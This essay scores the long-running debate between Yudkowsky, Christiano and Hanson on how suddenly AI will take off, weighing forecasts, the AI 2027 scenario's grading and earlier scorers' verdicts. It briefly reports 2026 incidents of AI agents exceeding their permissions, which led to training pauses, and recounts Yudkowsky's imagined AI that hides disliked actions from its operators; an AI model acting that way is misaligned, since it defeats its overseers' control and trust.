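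We may soon have much stronger evidence. If Anthropic's index kept rising by 25 points every six months, it would pass 50% in February 2027 and approach 100% a year later. Yudkowsky wasn't sure what Christiano meant by AI doing all of AI research, so he was reluctant to sound definite, but his first reaction was that it wouldn't happen before the end. Christiano could gain two or three bits if AI were verifiably doing nearly all the research at several laboratories for a year or more, and progress was fast but still measurable. Yudkowsky would gain at least as much if AI went from leading half the research to far beyond human ability within a few weeks.

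Christiano's prediction about money would become testable at the same time. He expected that when AI doubled the pace of research, similar AI would be creating at least hundreds of billions of dollars a year in other fields, with a median of about $1 trillion. OpenAI and Anthropic together earn far less than that, although their customers may get more value than they pay for. If the pace of research doubled in 2027, AI would have very little time to reach his median.

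### Kokotajlo's scenarios

Unlike either man, Kokotajlo wrote down what he expected to happen in each year from 2022 to 2026, in *What 2026 looks like* (August 2021). His predictions are much easier to compare with events than an argument about smoothness is.

Several of its details were accurate. He thought the largest training run by the end of 2024 would use about 5 × 10²⁵ operations, which is close to Epoch AI's estimate for Google's Gemini Ultra, one of the largest models of the time. He described companies building a large pretrained model into a bigger system and training the whole system by reinforcement learning to act as an agent, which is a fair summary of what they did from 2024 onwards. He also predicted a chatbot craze more than a year before ChatGPT was released.

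Other parts of the scenario were less accurate. He expected AI to match expert players of Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, in 2025, but Meta's program Cicero was already among the top 10% of players in an online league in November 2022. He also expected AI-driven propaganda and censorship to split the internet into separate ideological territories, which has happened much less than he described. There is no obvious way to give the scenario a single score, because it has dozens of details and no probabilities, but it clearly did better than most forecasts of its time.

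The essay doesn't favour either camp much. Kokotajlo described steady technical progress with modest economic effects, and stopped before any takeoff. Someone who expected continuous progress could have written the same essay, although Kokotajlo himself thought a fast takeoff likely.

*AI 2027*, which he published with Scott Alexander and three others in April 2025, continues through the takeoff. In early 2026 a fictional company's AI assistants make its algorithmic progress 50% faster. By March 2027 the company has a superhuman coder, but its progress is only four times as fast as without AI, because coding is no longer the bottleneck. By September progress is about 50 times as fast, and superintelligence follows by the end of the year.

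This path fits parts of both camps' predictions. There is a long series of intermediate systems, each of which helps build the next, as Christiano expects. But going from superhuman coding to superintelligence takes less than a year, a single company leads, and the wider economy has little time to respond, which is closer to what Yudkowsky expects.

The AI 2027 team graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress was going at about 65% of the predicted pace. Later reviews put the pace at about 75% and at 70–90%. The pace is the time the scenario took to reach the current level of progress, divided by the time that actually passed. For example, suppose the scenario has a test score rising evenly from 40% to 80% over eight months, and the real score after eight months is 66%. The scenario reached 66% after 5.2 months, so the pace is 5.2 divided by 8, or 65%.

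The same arithmetic can shift the scenario's later dates. In the scenario, the superhuman coder arrives 23 months after publication. It would arrive in May 2027 at 90% of the predicted pace, in November 2027 at 75%, and in March 2028 at 65%. Kokotajlo's own median for powerful AI was somewhat later than 2027 when he published the scenario, so a modest delay would not mean his forecast had failed.

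But a single figure for the pace depends on which measures the graders include, how they average them, and the shape of the predicted path between its dated points. A flaw in a test can also look like slow progress, as the faulty problems in FrontierMath did before Epoch AI corrected them. The authors also graded their own predictions, although the 65% figure doesn't suggest they were generous.

The more serious weakness is that the pace so far is weak evidence about the scenario's distinctive claim, that AI research will go from four times its normal speed to 50 times within six months. The predictions for 2025 and early 2026 mostly extend existing trends, and people in both camps could have accepted them. If progress in 2026 is at 75% of the predicted pace, the speedup could come a few months late, or it could never come because experiments and chips hold research back. Moving the predicted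 dates back assumes that the feedback is as strong as it is in the scenario, which is the point in dispute. For the same reason, a good grade on the early predictions shouldn't move anyone far towards either camp.

### Whether society is alarmed beforehand

Christiano wrote in 2018 that incredibly powerful AI would emerge in a world where "crazy stuff is already happening" and everyone is probably already freaking out. Yudkowsky thought Christiano was imagining a world full of people like himself, and in September 2021 he offered Covid as a counterexample. He pointed out that regulators were still moving slowly, and that rich countries had stopped scrambling to build vaccine factories once most of them had their doses. He accepted that the world was in some sense freaking out about the virus, but not in a way that led to the measures a worried person would choose.

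Covid is a less one-sided example than he suggested. Governments closed borders, spent trillions of dollars and had approved vaccines within a year of learning the virus's genetic sequence. They can clearly react on an enormous scale, but they did not react early or in the order that specialists recommended.

Christiano moved towards Yudkowsky on this point. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he wrote that there might be no "fire alarm" for AI, and probably no strong consensus about the danger until AI posed a meaningful risk of catastrophe each year. He thought there was a good chance the world would respond totally unproductively even with a consensus. A scorer should therefore treat the 2018 sentence as his expectation at the time, not as a settled part of the continuity view.

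AI has caused alarm. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of leading laboratories, including Kokotajlo, signed an open letter asking for protection for staff who warn the public. The Pew Research Center found in 2025 that 50% of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. In September 2026 Amodei called for slower development in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, publicly agreed.

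Some companies also slowed down. After incidents in which AI agents exceeded their permissions, OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks in August 2026 and delayed its largest planned training run until the end of the month. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In late September, OpenAI announced a broader pause on training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it had more safeguards.

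Yudkowsky had not expected this. In 2021 he imagined an AI that starts avoiding actions its operators would notice and dislike. He thought the operators would most likely be pleased with how well it behaved, and described their backing off in alarm as an unrealistically dignified way to die. He also expected people to wonder privately whether he was right while nobody could say so in public. The pauses were partial and the incidents differed from the one he imagined, but heads of large companies have said openly that AI is moving too fast, which is close to the opposite of the public silence he expected.

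He did better on what would follow. He said that if one group stopped, somebody else would go ahead, and Google announced a new leading model, Gemini 4 Argon, a few days after OpenAI's September pause. The pauses were also short. If time horizons double every four months, losing two weeks of progress leaves a company's agents with time horizons about 8% shorter than they would have been.

Governments have reacted much as he would have guessed. In September 2026 President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI. Days after OpenAI's broader pause, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed a voluntary, non-binding accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The US and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold further talks. In the European Union, a law that took effect in July postponed the main duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and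 August 2028. Governments are paying far more attention to AI than in 2021, but none of these measures currently prevents a company from training a more dangerous model.

If Christiano had put 70% on the heads of leading companies publicly calling for a slower pace, and at least one of them pausing training, before superintelligence arrived, and Yudkowsky had put 40% on it, Christiano would gain 0.8 bits over Yudkowsky. The weak response from governments earns Yudkowsky less than it seems, because by 2022 Christiano expected something similar. "Everyone" was an exaggeration in 2018 and still is, since half of Americans being more concerned than excited falls far short of a society that is freaking out.

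The pauses could also affect how sudden a takeoff might be. Christiano told Yudkowsky in 2021 that a hard takeoff was very likely if people refused to use AI to speed up AI research, or were unable to, and then one day became willing. Improvements that AI could have made gradually would then arrive together. A two-week pause is much too short for this to matter, and a pause that also stops training lets less unused ability build up. But if laboratories spent a year or two training stronger models without using them for AI research, and then began to use them, the mechanism Christiano described could produce something like the jump Yudkowsky predicted.

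## Why earlier scorers disagreed about who was right

Several people, including Yudkowsky himself, have scored parts of this debate, and their verdicts contradict one another. They mostly agreed about what had happened since 2008 but disagreed about which claims to score, how to word them and how much each should count.

### The item-by-item comparison of 2023

The most systematic attempt is *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong. To avoid picking convenient examples, the reviewer took every claim from one document, about 700 pages of debate and follow-up essays from 2008 to 2013. The reviewer worded each claim so that Yudkowsky affirmed it and Hanson denied it, then made an informal likelihood-ratio comparison, without numbers, by asking whose view would have left a believer more surprised by events.

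| Claim | Verdict in the post | Main objection or doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Cyc is not a promising approach to AI | Yudkowsky | It should count for more, because it shows that Hanson did not expect deep learning |
| AI comes before whole-brain emulations | Yudkowsky, by a little | Both men were very unsure about dates |
| AIs can't easily exchange what they have learned | Hanson | Developers still train most models from scratch |
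| Improvements in one AI project won't help others much | Hanson | Yudkowsky may have meant the changes an AI makes to itself |
| Algorithms matter much more than computing power | Hanson | Better algorithms produced a lot of the progress |
| Human knowledge matters little compared with the right design | Unclear, leaning to Hanson | Game-playing programs point the other way |
| Simple designs will work across many fields | Depends on the reading | Yudkowsky may never have claimed it |

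Cyc is a huge database of facts that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat and his staff entered by hand in logical form. Hanson admired it in 2008 and expected serious AI projects to import its knowledge if Lenat was even roughly right about how much knowledge matters. Yudkowsky proposed a test that replaced every English name in an AI with a random symbol to see what the AI could still do. A chess program would play just as well, but he thought Cyc would be left with only a little simple mathematics. By 2011 Hanson acknowledged that Cyc might hold too little knowledge or the wrong kind.

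The reviewer concluded that Hanson did a little better overall and that reasonable weightings ranged from a tie to a clear win for him, though even that range is too narrow. If each of the first five claims is worth one bit, Hanson leads three to two. But he won the third and fourth for much the same reason, that AI laboratories settled on similar neural networks, and counting them as one claim ties the score at two each. A scorer who cares only about takeoff could instead drop the claims about Cyc and brain emulation, which concern what kind of AI would work first, and Hanson would win all the remaining claims.

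Commenters also disputed the third claim itself. The reviewer pointed out that developers can adapt a language model to handle images, and can average the weights of two image generators to get a sensible mixture. One commenter replied that averaging works only when the models share a starting point and early training, which most large language models don't. Another would have given this claim to Yudkowsky and the claim about human knowledge to Hanson, and those two changes would roughly cancel out.

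A more basic objection was that the post credited Hanson with views he would have rejected. Hanson agreed with Lenat that people overrate architecture (the basic design of an AI), but he concluded that people should write knowledge into the machine by hand. One commenter inferred that on Hanson's view deep learning could not have worked at all, which overstates his position. Hanson also wrote that other designs might well beat Cyc, and in 2011 he approvingly cited the success of massive data over elegant theories. But he did expect that people would have to arrange the knowledge much more than they did.

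### Algorithms and computing power

The claim about computing power shows how much the score depends on wording. Yudkowsky expected better algorithms to matter most during an intelligence explosion, and he guessed that a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996, could run a mind about as smart as a human's. Hanson thought AI mostly succeeds when hardware becomes cheap enough to run old methods more intensively, and in 2011 he gave new architecture "only small credit" for recent successes.

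Both statements look too strong. At the yearly rates given earlier (four- to fivefold for training computation and three- to sixfold for algorithms), algorithms account for roughly 40–55% of the combined growth on a logarithmic scale. That favors Hanson against the claim that algorithms matter much more than computing power, but Yudkowsky against the claim that new architecture deserves only small credit, especially since the transformer produced most of the measured gains up to 2023.

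One commenter imagined sending either modern AI chips or modern research papers back to 2008. The commenter thought the chips might have helped researchers invent transformers a little faster, but the papers would have got them a long way on the hardware they had. We can partly check this using the fastest supercomputer of 2008, which performed about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At full speed it would have needed about three weeks to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and ten years to train GPT-3. The papers would have been very valuable, but researchers would still have had to wait for hardware.

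Yudkowsky's guess about desktop computers is harder to score because it concerns what is possible, so the failure to build a human-level mind on one can't refute it. A commenter cited the language models that people were running on laptops by 2023 as partial support. Another replied that these models were far worse than GPT-4 and could not keep learning, whereas Yudkowsky had meant something at human level. The reply is right, but the guess remains open.

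### Yudkowsky's own verdict

Yudkowsky gave his verdict in early September 2021, in *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*. He said that reality had turned out to be much further from Hanson's view than his own was. He was unpleasantly surprised that such simple systems could work across many kinds of task, and that they improved so quickly with more computation. He told Ngo that Hanson had expected AI to need training in many separate domains, and so had not thought that something like GPT-3 should exist.

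Yudkowsky also remembered arguing that humans have a visual cortex but no "Car Design Cortex", so one general design must be able to learn many skills. The 2023 reviewer searched the debate for this argument and couldn't find it. Yudkowsky had said that human-level AI would work across many fields, and that only about ten insights, or perhaps one or two, separated existing AI from it. But neither statement implies a simple design. The reviewer pointed out that rockets are complicated even though a few insights explain how to steer them.

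Yudkowsky's own standards also count against giving him much credit here. He told Christiano that calling GPT-2 and GPT-3 unsurprising afterwards wasn't enough, and that people should say such things in advance. When Ngo asked whether he had made any predictions between 2008 and 2015 about what AI would be able to do before AGI, he couldn't think of any. His general outlook was more compatible with GPT-3 than Hanson's, so he deserves a little credit, but much less than he would for a written forecast.

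How general a model is and whether it was a jump in progress are separate questions. One participant in an online discussion plotted GPT-3 on a graph of scores on the Penn Treebank, an old test of text prediction, and found it about one or two years ahead of ordinary progress. That is a jump by the one-year threshold suggested earlier for AI, but not a dramatic one.

Yudkowsky made his largest concession in the same verdict. He had argued to Hanson that self-improvement would make fast gains possible, but he now thought that AI might reach or pass human level simply through more computation. He therefore found it more plausible that the world could have AGI for a while before it became superintelligent. Christiano expects such a period, but Yudkowsky doubted that it would help.

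Yudkowsky discussed the mistake with Ngo on 14 September 2021. He said he had concentrated on his best answer to Hanson, partly because the audience took Hanson so seriously, and had overlooked a more boring way for Hanson to be wrong. He still thought his argument about self-improvement was correct, but said it was about something other than what turned out to matter first. Ngo replied that the argument was wrong because it depended on the unstated assumption that nothing else would make self-improvement less relevant, and Yudkowsky agreed.

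A scorer should therefore separate the claim that a sufficiently smart AI could rapidly improve itself, which is still open, from the expectation that AI would need self-improvement to make fast gains. That expectation has failed, as Yudkowsky accepts.

Another claim he made in the September discussion has held up less well. He said GPT-3 "doesn't scale", and expected AGI to look more like MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. He probably meant that GPT-3 had no good way to use extra computation once it was trained, whereas MuZero can search further ahead. He can't have meant that bigger language models wouldn't be better, because he had just said how quickly such systems improve. Developers have since built reasoning models, which are language models that can make good use of extra computation after training. They learn partly by trial and error, as MuZero did, so he was right about what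 GPT-3 lacked but wrong if he thought language models could not acquire it.

### Short programs and vast amounts of text

Language models have confused the debate about whether intelligence comes from simple general methods or from accumulated knowledge more than they have any other. Hanson argued that people get most of their power from what earlier generations worked out. He thought humans with slightly better brains, alone in a forest, would still lose to a society that knew more. Yudkowsky answered that a better architecture let humans overtake animals that had been adapting for millions of years.

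In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero became better at Go than any person after three days of playing against itself, without learning from human games. Yudkowsky took this as strong evidence that centuries of human skill were worth little. Hanson replied that it was very weak evidence, because his view had always allowed narrow tools to improve quickly without much knowledge. That defence is fair for a board game, but it doesn't cover a system that works across many fields.

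The 2023 reviewer countered that two later programs, for the video games StarCraft II and Dota 2, could not learn without human examples to start from. That is true of DeepMind's StarCraft program, but OpenAI's Dota program began with random play and learned from games against itself, although people designed its rewards and scripted some of its choices. So complicated games support Hanson's view less clearly than the reviewer thought.

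Both camps can claim language models as a victory, because the verdict depends on which scorable version of their predictions is used. nanoGPT, a teaching program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, defines and trains a small version of GPT-2 in about 600 lines of code, which looks like a simple general method. But GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and some recent models on around 15 trillion, which looks like accumulated knowledge.

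| Scorable version | Result by late 2026 | Favours |
|---|---|---|
| A short program is enough to define and train a general language model | True of the core program | Yudkowsky |
| A general AI needs a separately built part for each field | False | Yudkowsky |
| People must enter an AI's knowledge by hand in logical form | False | Yudkowsky |
| The most general AI systems learn from a large part of what people have written | True | Hanson |
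| An AI can become highly skilled without human examples of the skill | True in games, partly true in mathematics | Yudkowsky |

The result in the last row is partial because the learning started from a model already trained on text. In January 2025 DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a model that learned to reason from rewards for correct answers, without human-written solutions to imitate. Its score on a US mathematics contest rose from 16% to 71%. But DeepSeek had first trained it on almost 15 trillion tokens of ordinary text, including plenty of mathematics. Yudkowsky could therefore cite the rise in support of his view, while Hanson could cite the earlier training in support of his.

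Suppose Yudkowsky's view gave short programs a 70% chance and Hanson's gave them 30%, while Yudkowsky's view gave the need for a vast amount of human text a 40% chance and Hanson's gave it 80%. The short programs would then favor Yudkowsky by 1.2 bits, and the need for text would favor Hanson by 1 bit. A scorer who looked at only one of these results would find a clear winner, but a scorer who counted both would put Yudkowsky ahead by only about 0.2 bits.

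The importance of human text also supports continuity less than it seems to. Hanson expected the need for accumulated knowledge to slow any single AI project, because no project could recreate that knowledge alone. But most of the text was already available to any large company, and a model can learn from it in a few months. The need for text therefore does little to stop AI from improving quickly, though it does make it harder for one laboratory to get far ahead of the others, since they can all use much the same text. Hanson's argument still partly holds for knowledge that nobody has written down, such as how a particular factory runs.

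### A forecast about simple code

The 2023 reviewer thought AI was improving through many small steps, as Hanson expected, and cited Sam Altman's remark that GPT-4 improved on GPT-3 in many little ways. A commenter disagreed, predicting that within two to three years someone would match GPT-4's performance and efficiency with extremely simple code, and that at most two concrete insights would separate the new system from GPT-3. The commenter reasoned that the first system to reach a new level often contains clumsy tricks, which later developers remove.

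Meta's Llama 3.1 models came close to meeting this in July 2024. The 70-billion-parameter version did about as well as the original GPT-4 on common benchmarks. Training it took roughly 6 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a third of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Meta used a standard transformer with minor changes, but the software for running thousands of chips together was complex.

The forecast was therefore right about performance and efficiency, and about simple code if that means the code for the network itself. Its limit of two insights is more doubtful. Meta attributed its gains mainly to better data and larger scale, and the better data came from many filters and adjustments. The commenter won if "use more and better text" counts as one insight, but Hanson did if each filter counts separately. The commenter gave no probability, so the result earns no bits.

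### Garfinkel's criticism

Ben Garfinkel reached a harsher verdict on Yudkowsky in a 2022 essay. He argued that people should not give Yudkowsky's estimates of AI risk more weight than those of other thoughtful researchers, because Yudkowsky had repeatedly made dramatic and overconfident predictions about technology. As a young man, for example, Yudkowsky thought nanotechnology would probably kill everyone within about a decade. In the early 2000s he also worked on AGI designs that seem to have led nowhere.

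One objection is that Garfinkel selected failures. He called the examples "cherry-picked" in the essay and later explained how he chose them. He had read old papers, blog posts and mailing lists, formed an impression that Yudkowsky's record was worse than people thought, and used the examples that came to mind first. He had planned to present them as the main predictions of each stage of Yudkowsky's career, but dropped that claim because he couldn't defend it. He accepted that he should have told readers this, and that he hadn't shown how to weigh the failures against Yudkowsky's early insights. He still thought the record suggested a substantial bias.

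The examples show that Yudkowsky can be very confident and wrong, which matters to anyone who would otherwise adopt his probabilities. They can't show how often this happens, because Garfinkel didn't count the successes. They are also weak evidence about takeoff, since Yudkowsky could be wrong about nanotechnology and still be right about AI. Garfinkel made a narrower claim about takeoff, which was that nobody in the early 2000s had good enough arguments to be highly confident it would be sudden. As evidence, he cited the number of people who became more sympathetic to a gradual takeoff once someone wrote down the case for it.

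Ngo objected that almost anyone who makes big claims in a new field will have a mixed record, and that people who avoid such claims only look more reliable. He thought Yudkowsky was overconfident but still unusually good at finding the ideas that mattered. Garfinkel agreed that Yudkowsky was innovative, but said that how far to trust his probabilities was a separate question. Both could be right, since Ngo was judging Yudkowsky's skill at finding important ideas and Garfinkel was judging the reliability of his forecasts.

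Some critics also applied uneven standards. One argued that Yudkowsky had no real track record because he had made so few scorable forecasts, but then welcomed Garfinkel's essay, which relied on equally unscored failures. Another participant called this inconsistent. The critic replied that when someone claims to have done well, it is reasonable to point out apparent mistakes even if nobody can score them precisely. That seems fair, but the same standard has to apply to apparent successes.

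In late 2021, Christiano listed questions on which he expected to forecast better than Yudkowsky. He thought Yudkowsky overestimated how often trends break and how far ahead DeepMind was, underestimated how much spending on AI would grow, and expected powerful AI too soon. Christiano was right about DeepMind and spending. The record on trends is mixed, and fast progress in mathematics has made Yudkowsky's shorter timelines look better. Christiano would probably win a test limited to his own list, while Yudkowsky would probably win one on whether AI turned out more general than people expected.

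### Credit for taking AI seriously early

Yudkowsky has also claimed credit for recognising the importance of AGI before most people. Ngo pointed out that the effective altruism community had moved strongly towards Yudkowsky's views over the previous decade, and he considered this better evidence than anything in Garfinkel's essay. This shift is good evidence that Yudkowsky noticed something important, and Garfinkel accepted that Yudkowsky's writing had probably done a lot of good.

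Garfinkel denied that this makes Yudkowsky's probabilities more accurate, and gave the example of someone who said in 2020 that there was a 50% chance of full-scale nuclear war within five years. After Russia invaded Ukraine, most people would have raised their own estimates but kept them far below 50%. Suppose they went from 1% to 5%, and 5% was the right figure all along. Under the logarithmic score, the person who said 50% would on average lose 0.71 bits compared with a perfect forecaster, while the people who first said 1% would lose only 0.06, even though they later moved towards 50%.

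Early concern about AI is even less useful for deciding between gradual and sudden takeoff. In 2008 Hanson also thought machine intelligence would be extremely important and would probably arrive this century. He deserves as much credit for saying so as Yudkowsky does, so their early concern isn't evidence for one's view of takeoff over the other's.
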